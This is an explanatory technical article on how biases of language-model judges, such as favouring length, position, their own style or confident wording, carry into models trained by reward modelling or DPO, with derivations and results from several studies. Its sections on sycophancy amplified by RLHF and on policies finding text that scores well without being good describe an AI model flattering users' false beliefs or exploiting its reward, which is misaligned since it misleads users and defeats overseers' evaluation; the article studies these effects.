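# How biases of language-model judges pass through reward-model training and direct preference optimisation

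## How one model's judgments train another

An LLM judge is a large language model that picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer. Developers use them to rank finished models and to produce training data for new ones, work that human annotators used to do. Lower cost explains much of the change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports prices between 0.31 and 7.28 US dollars per thousand comparisons for five judge models from 2026, so a hundred thousand comparisons cost less than a thousand dollars.

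Judge models' verdicts are usable but imperfect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models with human experts on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. With ties left out, the judges picked the same answer as the experts in 79 to 85 per cent of cases. They scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on a chance-corrected scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a systematic bias pushes labels in the same direction, so a model trained on them can learn the bias too.

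Two methods can train a new model on a judge's preference labels. One first trains a reward model to predict the judge's preferences, then trains the new model to increase its reward-model scores. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the new model directly on the labels. Both can use the same labels, so we can compare how the same bias affects each method.

### From a prompt to a label

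The test set that Lukassen and colleagues used includes this school arithmetic question: a magazine costs half as much as a book, the book costs $4, and a pen costs $1 less than a magazine; how much is the pen? Suppose one answer solves this in one line: the magazine costs $2, so the pen costs $1. A second answer reaches the same result through the same steps, but adds a sentence or two of redundant text to each step.

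A script pastes the question and both answers into a prompt for the judge. Lukassen and colleagues used a typical prompt in their tests, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter, A or B. The script uses the letter to label the winning answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The question and its two labelled answers form a preference pair.

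In its basic form, the training file holds only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It leaves out the judge's explanation, how close the decision was, and which answer came first in the judge's prompt. If the padded answer about the pen wins because it is long, the resulting pair looks exactly like one in which the longer answer won on merit.

Fewer than a hundred preference pairs can be enough to change a small model. The 2026 study *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* drew eight answers to each of 32 prompts from one small language model and formed 382 pairs, with the answers in each pair differing in length by at most 100 characters. A judge assessed every pair twice, and the study kept the 307 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. A first DPO run used 89 of these and took four and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The trained model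 won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, and its answers no longer contained the repetition that was the fault the judges had identified most often.

### Four biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call a judge biased when its verdicts shift systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays the same. If a judge misses a false statement because it lacks the knowledge, they count that as an error rather than a bias. Four biases matter here.

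Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their content doesn't justify, as when a judge picks the padded solution to the pen problem over the equally correct short one. Current judges vary in the direction of this bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. A doubling in length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though longer medical answers may contain more medical information. Controlled tests give more mixed results. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, expanded answers to almost three times their length so that a fair judge should call a tie, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, favouring the long version, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored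 −0.12, favouring the short one. All five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalised padding, changing 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance when the better answer was padded. Their prompt told them to ignore length, which may account for some of the difference from other studies, though a judge that followed the instruction would not have penalised padding either.

A judge has position bias if it prefers an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, it may pick the first answer, then pick the other one when the two are swapped. Of the four biases, this one has shrunk most clearly. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers in 439 comparisons and counted the verdicts that changed, subtracting the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. After this correction, the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37% and 21% of their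 verdicts, while the five judges from 2026 changed between 1% and 6%. But the improvement does not extend to every model in use. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's win rate departs from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rank its own answer above an equally good answer from another model. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight, although no judge knew which model had written which answer.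 The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference more strictly, as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. A judge that both likes and writes bullet points could show a large effect in Ansari and colleagues' comparison but a small one under this definition. The distinction matters less for training than for psychology, because the labels reward the judge's style in both cases.

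The last bias is a preference for confident wording. A judge with this bias picks "undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" over a hedged but correct reply. The evidence on current judges is thinnest for this bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers in assertive language and right answers in hesitant language, then asked three models to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and the other two did so 92 and 93 per cent of the time. Without results for the same answers in neutral wording, we can't tell how many of the mistakes the wording caused. Zhou and colleagues did compare verdicts before and after the wording changed, but on judges from 2025 or earlier. Assertive wording overturned 6 per cent of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 per cent of those of Qwen3-8B, and 68 per cent of those of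 Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging.

### Training a reward model first

The older of the two methods begins by turning preference pairs into a scoring function. An explicit reward model is typically a language model with its text output replaced by a single number. It reads a prompt x and one answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The pairs contain no scores, only winners and losers, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that answer y⁺ beats answer y⁻ at

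P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ],

where E stands for the average over all preference pairs. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has meaning only next to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

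In the second stage the scores guide the policy, the model that will eventually answer users' prompts. Simply maximising the score would be risky. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that wanders far enough from them will sooner or later find text that scores well without being good. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for departing from a reference model, usually the model from which training starts:

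maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the average is over answers that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), again over the policy's own answers. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

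Developers pursue this objective with several algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, compares each reward with the forecast of a second network called the critic, and makes answers that beat the forecast more likely, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *WildTrace* (2026) explains that dropping the critic reduces the computing resources needed for training. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy.

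A judge can also score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, without preference pairs or a reward model, but the comparison with DPO does not cover this method.

### Letting the policy be its own reward model

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference model and removes the separate scorer. Its loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ].

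This is the reward-model loss with one substitution. In place of the score r(x, y) stands the quantity

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) writes out as the reward inside the DPO objective. It is usually called the implicit reward. An answer has a positive implicit reward if the policy has become more likely to write it than the reference model, and a negative one if the policy has become less likely to write it.

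The substitution also explains why DPO needs no separate reward model. Comparing a policy with its reference model gives every possible answer a score, which is how much more or less likely the policy is to produce that answer than the reference model is. DPO trains this score to match the judge's labels. Because the score is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, fitting it to the labels trains the policy directly. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, DPO and training through a reward model would produce the same policy.

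At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied chance that the chosen answer wins is 50 per cent. To raise that chance to 88 per cent, the implicit rewards must differ by 2. With β = 0.1, a common setting and the one in the miniature pipeline above, the log-ratios must then differ by 20, which means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The change per token is much smaller, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, each token in a chosen answer of 200 tokens must become about a tenth more likely on average, while each token in a 20-token answer must become about 2.7 times as likely.

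### Whose answers the judge compares

The answers in preference pairs are on-policy if the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if they came from another model or an earlier version of the same one. The distinction is a matter of degree, because the model starts to move away from its earlier answers with the first training step.

In PPO and GRPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them, even if all the labels used to train the reward model came from other systems. The reward model thus extrapolates the judge's verdicts to answers the judge never saw. Basic DPO, by contrast, trains only on a fixed set of pairs that the judge has compared. Developers can bring DPO closer to on-policy training by sampling new answers from the current model and sending them to the judge, as the pipeline with the 32 prompts did to obtain its pairs.

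The source of the answers also limits which biases can act. A judge cannot favour its own writing if none of the answers is its own, although it may still favour a model with a similar style. It also cannot reward length if both answers are equally long. Before running DPO, *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) discards pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words. This limit is looser than the 100-character limit in the miniature pipeline.

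### Current recipes

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) observes that open training recipes have relied heavily on strong models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, for preference data, and proposes a way to do without them. The paper argues that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than the quality of either, so a model can still learn something from a modest answer paired with a worse one. In a trial on a model with 8 billion parameters, no model above 3 billion parameters was used to write or label the pairs, and performance suffered little.

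Olmo 3, an open family of language models, combines this idea with an LLM judge. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a DPO stage that pairs a capable model's answers with deliberately worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data contain 125,000 such pairs, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Slightly under half of the labels come from a judge. The answers it compared were written by other models and were mostly off-policy for the model in training.

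A trait that appears after preference training need not have come from a judge's bias. In the same study, the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, so a rule such as "the stronger model's answer wins" has side effects too.

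On the reward-model side, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a set-up close to the two-stage method. One model serves as the "gold-standard" judge. Its preferences supply about 164,000 training examples for other judges, which then guide the training of policies, and the gold-standard judge evaluates the outcome. Researchers can use this set-up to measure what is lost between the first judge and the final policy, but not to detect the first judge's own biases. If the gold-standard judge overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them will look successful.

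## Why both methods inherit the same bias in the ideal case

A judge that favours long answers treats length as if it were a little extra quality. To see what this does to training, we can write the extra into the Bradley-Terry model. Let r*(y) be the score that an answer deserves on quality alone, and let φ(y) be a measurable property of its text, such as its length in hundreds of words. The bias weight b is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of φ. For two answers to the same prompt, the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

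P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r*(y₁) − r*(y₂) + b( φ(y₁) − φ(y₂) ) ).

Setting b = 0 gives the unbiased case. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses this form for human annotators, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language-model judges. A real judge may reward length in an essay and penalise it in an arithmetic problem. The argument still holds, because bφ can stand for any bonus that depends only on the prompt and the answer.

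### From biased labels to a biased policy

Take the reward model first. Suppose that developers collect an unlimited number of verdicts, that these cover every pair of answers that matters, and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent any scoring function. For each pair, the loss is then smallest when the fitted probability equals the rate at which the judge actually prefers y₁. Since σ always rises with its input, equal probabilities imply equal score differences:

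r(y₁) − r(y₂) = [ r*(y₁) + bφ(y₁) ] − [ r*(y₂) + bφ(y₂) ].

So the reward model learns r* + bφ, give or take a constant for each prompt that affects nothing.

The second stage needs further assumptions. The policy must be able to represent any distribution over answers, the optimiser must find the exact maximum, and the reference model must give every answer some probability above zero. Under these conditions we can rewrite the objective as

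E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one, and it doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The only part left to improve is the last KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. With the learned reward r* + bφ put in, the best policy is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( ( r*(y) + bφ(y) ) / β ).

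*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, solves the same equation for the reward to get r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO fits the remaining difference in implicit rewards to the labels. With unlimited labels and a flexible policy, that difference must also match the judge's rates, so the implicit reward becomes r* + bφ plus a constant, which is fixed because the policy's probabilities sum to one. With the same β and reference model, DPO ends at exactly the policy above.

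Shi, Song and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) that the two methods perform equally well when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum. Real training breaks these conditions, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that the equivalence also fails when the reference model favours the rejected answers too strongly. Any difference in how the two methods treat a bias must come from such departures, because under ideal conditions the same labels lead both methods to the same result.

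### How a mild preference becomes a near-certainty

Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer by one unit of φ, and b = 0.5. The judge prefers the longer answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62 per cent. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, the trained policy's odds of writing the longer one are e^(0.5/β) to 1. At β = 0.5 the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the policy writes the longer answer 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 they are about 148 to 1, and it writes the longer answer 99 per cent of the time.

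At β = 1 the policy would write the longer answer exactly as often as the judge prefers it. Any smaller β makes the policy more one-sided than the judge, because training divides the judge's log-odds by β. The table gives the result for three strengths of bias, again assuming equally good answers and even starting odds.

| Judge prefers the longer answer | b | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
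|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 86% | 1.78 | 86% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The top row uses an illustrative case from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), in which stress shifts the preferences of a fifth of human raters by 15 percentage points and so moves the overall rate from 50 to 53 per cent. When β is small, even a bias of this size has a large effect on the policy. Mixing in unbiased labels does little to reduce the effect. If an unbiased source supplied half of the labels in the b = 0.5 example, the overall preference for the longer answer would fall from 62 to 56 per cent, but the policy at β = 0.1 would still write the longer answer 92 per cent of the time.

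The bottom row comes from a real judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some of them. They estimated this judge's bias weight in favour of the padded answers at 1.78. The estimates for two other inexpensive judges, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were 1.45 and 1.32, while the strongest of the fifteen judges showed no such bias. A b of 0.5 is therefore mild for a cheap judge but too high for a frontier one.

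Ferrara and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model with DPO. They added a signature to each answer in a public data set, using first names that signalled a gender and an ethnicity. They then simulated sixty annotators who favoured certain names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average, which means choosing the favoured name 73 per cent of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. The policy initially used favoured and unfavoured names equally often, but after training it chose favoured names with probability 0.96. A signature is easy to change without altering the rest of the answer, so this experiment is close to the idealised two-answer case. Length may follow the prediction less closely.

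### Why more verdicts do not remove the bias

More labels make the estimate of r* + bφ more precise but do not remove the bias term bφ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about raters who share working conditions. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less certain, but adding raters does not change the average shift in preference. Repeated verdicts from a single judge model are an extreme case because they all have the same bias.

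A statistician also cannot separate the two parts afterwards from the verdicts, because adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the bias weight leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges and found that every value of the bias weight fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. When they used Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts to find the five best answers out of thirty, the uncorrected ranking recovered only half of them, and more comparisons did not improve it.

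Separating bias from quality requires information beyond the ordinary comparisons. This can be a set of trusted labels, or pairs that present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Quality is equal by construction in such pairs, so any preference between the versions must be bias. The estimates in the table rest on a similar assumption. Xu and colleagues assigned the padding independently of quality, so they could attribute the judges' preference for it to bias.

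A judge can also make mistakes that do not turn into a learned preference. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In these models, the gap between the judge's preferences and the target population's affects the fitted weights when the gap correlates with the features. If a judge errs as often in favour of long answers as against them, the errors do not change the weight on length.

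### The covariance theorem

A model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, which differ in quality as well as length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for this general case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage method with human labels. The paper is about sycophancy, defined as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied, but the formula holds for any bounded measure g(y) of an answer y.

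The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the weight w(y) = exp( r(y)/β ), then divides by Z, the average weight. The policy's average of g is therefore E_ref[ g·w ] / Z. Subtracting the starting model's average gives

E_π[ g ] − E_ref[ g ] = Cov_ref( g, w ) / Z.

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's own answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their exp(βr) is exp(r/β) here.) In the example with b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the longer answer has a weight of 148 and the shorter one a weight of 1. The covariance is 36.9 and Z is 74.7, so the share of longer answers rises by 36.9/74.7, or 49 percentage points, from 50 to 99 per cent.

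For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the behaviour's share under the starting model, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification practically disappears when the starting model is already confident, so that p is close to 0 or 1, but how close p must be depends on β. If 1 per cent of the starting model's answers are long and b = 0.5, their share grows to 2.7 per cent at β = 0.5 but to 60 per cent at β = 0.1.

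When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β. A yes-or-no behaviour then becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't, and less common if their average reward is lower.

With strong optimisation, a behaviour's average reward can mispredict whether it spreads, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose half of the starting model's answers are long and all score 1, while one in a hundred short answers scores 3 and the rest score 0. Long answers have by far the better average. Their share rises from 50 to 70 per cent at β = 1, but with stronger optimisation it falls to 60 per cent at β = 0.5 and 3 per cent at β = 0.25, where the rare high-scoring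 short answers dominate. A behaviour with a low average reward can likewise spread because a few answers that show it score extremely well. A bias test that compares average scores therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only for weak optimisation.

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie for the top score, the change in g is

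N · Cov_ref( g, U^(N−1) ).

This account describes best-of-n selection exactly and assumes nothing about training. Selection depends on the ranking of the answers, not on the distance between their scores, so even a tiny bias can have a large effect. Suppose half the answers are long and the reward model scores every long answer just above every short one. Best-of-4 then returns a short answer only when all four draws are short, so it returns a long one 94 per cent of the time. In practice, differences in quality would break up this ordering, and a small bias would change the winner less often.

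### From a labeller's bias to a gap in reward

The covariance theorem takes the reward as given. To explain where a gap in reward comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They take the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer and average them over all such pairs. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward difference equals these log-odds for each pair, so the average equals the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of answer.

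The kind of answer with the higher raw win rate can still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed comparisons overall. But its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average.

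Real preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers where the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 while the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove a bound on this mismatch. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the fitted probabilities are off by an average of 2 percentage points, then average log-odds above about 0.22 in favour of one side guarantee that the reward favours that side too.

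Shapira and colleagues' theorems use only the probabilities with which labellers prefer one answer to another, so an LLM judge and a human annotator with the same b produce the same policy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their findings support feedback from written rules or from other models, which would avoid inheriting human annotators' biases, but the theorems do not give models this advantage.

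Their experiments used three existing public reward models, trained on human preferences, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took questions from quizzes such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added either a hint that the user believed a wrong answer or a follow-up that challenged the model's first reply. They then generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. They acknowledge that the different instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, so some of that gap could reflect style.

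Next they divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a separate 8-billion-parameter model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Training the same model with PPO also made it more sycophantic. These results support the link from reward to behaviour, but they do not test the earlier link from a known bias in the labels to the reward.

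In the same paper, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common. Whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, it subtracts a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that shows the behaviour. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the uncorrected one in KL divergence among all policies in which the behaviour is no more common than at the start. In the two-answer example, the penalty is exactly b, which restores even odds. They do not test how the correction affects the model's other abilities.

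### Growth without bias

The penalty equals b in that example only because the two answers are equally good. Suppose instead that the judge is indifferent to length, so b = 0, but long answers are correct more often. Half of the starting model's answers are long, and 60 per cent of these are correct, against 40 per cent of the short ones. A correct answer earns one more point of reward than a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the share of long answers rises from 50 to 58 per cent. The covariance is positive because length goes with correctness, so the policy's answers get longer as they get more accurate. Preventing any rise in the share of long answers would take a penalty of 0.15 points on each one, although the judge has no length bias to remove.

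As β shrinks further, the policy writes almost nothing but correct answers, and the share of long ones levels off at 60 per cent, which was their share among correct answers before training. With a bias of b = 0.5, the share exceeds 99 per cent at β = 0.1. So a trained model that writes longer answers than its predecessor may have learned from a biased judge, from a fair judge in a domain where good answers are long, or from some mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the increase in length alone. This uncertainty also affects attempts to correct the bias. Xu and colleagues found that adjusting for a bias improved their rankings only when quality and the suspected feature were weakly correlated. Above a threshold correlation, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up, the adjustment removed more real quality than bias.

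### Text, author or presentation

The derivation's only restriction on the bias bφ is that it must be a function of the prompt and the answer, which are all that a reward model and a policy can use. It therefore matters whether a judge's bias depends on the answer's text, on who wrote the answer, or only on how the judge's prompt presented the pair.

Length and confident wording are properties of the text, so a reward model can learn to reward them and a policy can learn to produce them. In the ideal case, both methods therefore inherit the judge's bias towards them in full.

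Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, but the basic training file does not record who wrote each answer. If the judge's prompt names the authors, the judge may react to a name that neither training method receives. Usually the prompt omits the names, so the judge can favour its own answers only through their style, and self-preference is then also a text bias. In practice, the traces of that style may be too subtle for a small reward model to detect, which is one way the results can differ from the ideal case.

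Ferrara and colleagues prove a related result about labels from several annotators. A policy can acquire the part of a bias that all annotators share, but it cannot represent the part that differs between them, because that part depends on who gave the label. Pooling verdicts from two judges with length biases of 0.8 and 0.2 would leave a policy with a bias of about 0.5 for equally good answers. Mixing judges removes a text bias only if their biases point in opposite directions.

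Position bias depends on the order in which a judge sees the answers. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't prefer an answer for its position. Lukassen and colleagues point out that five of the nine tests in CALM, a standard set of bias tests for judges, don't apply to reward models because those tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. If the script that presents answers to the judge shuffles them at random, position bias favours no particular kind of text. If it always puts one model's answers first, the bias turns into a preference for that model's writing, and both training methods can learn it.

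## Where a reward model and DPO treat the same biased labels differently

Reward-model training and DPO would both copy a judge's text biases in full if they had unlimited verdicts, fully flexible models and an exact optimiser. Real training has none of these, and its limits affect the two methods differently. One difference exists before training on any data, because the two methods compute an answer's score differently.

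### A score from the whole answer or from its tokens

A language model converts the text it has read so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model takes the representation h(x, y) of the prompt and the complete answer and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u, so that r(x, y) = u · h(x, y). DPO's implicit reward comes from the same kind of network but adds up one term per token:

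r̂(x, y) = β Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_t is the answer's t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one training step on one preference pair does to the score of some other answer. To get a readable formula they held the hidden representations fixed and let training change only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the score of a new answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

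Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ].

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ) measures how far the model is from ranking the training pair correctly. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected one's. The rest measures similarity, so a new answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it contains. Since representations largely encode meaning, the rewards for "Yes, I agree" and "That matches my view" should rise together.

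The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. If they are identical, the coefficient is positive and similarity helps, as before. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a plausible choice in the other's place. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so training that makes "certainly" more likely at the start of an answer takes probability away from "definitely". An answer that opens with "definitely" can therefore lose implicit reward even though it means the same thing.

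Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, marked as chosen, and four disagreeing answers, marked as rejected, and used them to train explicit and implicit reward models from the same four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit ones scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts, when guessing would have scored 0.5. The implicit reward models almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreeing answers.

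Eight handwritten answers are an extreme case, so a larger experiment is a better guide to practice. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a public set of chat answers judged by GPT-4, and another on RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. The table gives the average share of test pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

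| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

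The implicit reward did worse than the explicit models whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Rewording also hurt the explicit models, which lost more points on UltraFeedback but started from a higher level. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better, and it led by ten points on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that lead open.

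They ruled out one popular explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, that DPO has to learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, although the underlying model produced no correct routes.

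Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already reported the weakness in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On new pairs from the training data set, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the explicit one winning 52 per cent of the comparisons. On other data sets the explicit reward won over 90 per cent, though by small margins. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. They tested mostly on chat and summaries, which may be why they did not find the reversal on maths and code.

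### Biased words and biased styles

Neither group studied a judge's bias, so the consequences for bias are inferences. If a judge favours confident wording and the chosen answers keep using "undoubtedly" and "clearly", an explicit reward model would probably learn to reward an assertive tone in general, including phrases that never appeared in a chosen answer. DPO should raise the probability of the particular words in the chosen answers, and might even lower that of a synonym such as "without question". The DPO bias would be narrower, but users might see just as much of it, because a policy can sound confident by reusing the same few words. A matched-pair test, which scores two answers that differ only in the suspected feature, could miss this bias if it uses different assertive words from the ones DPO reinforced.

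An explicit reward model should learn a bias towards a general style better than DPO does, because no fixed set of words marks such a style. But some styles do have fixed markers, such as the symbols for bullet points and bold text. These symbols recur in answers on every subject, so DPO can learn them the same way it learns a word. Length is a special case, because DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

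Direct measurement suggests that these differences can be small. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on the same labels. The reward model scored the biased answer higher in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs, and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4 per cent.

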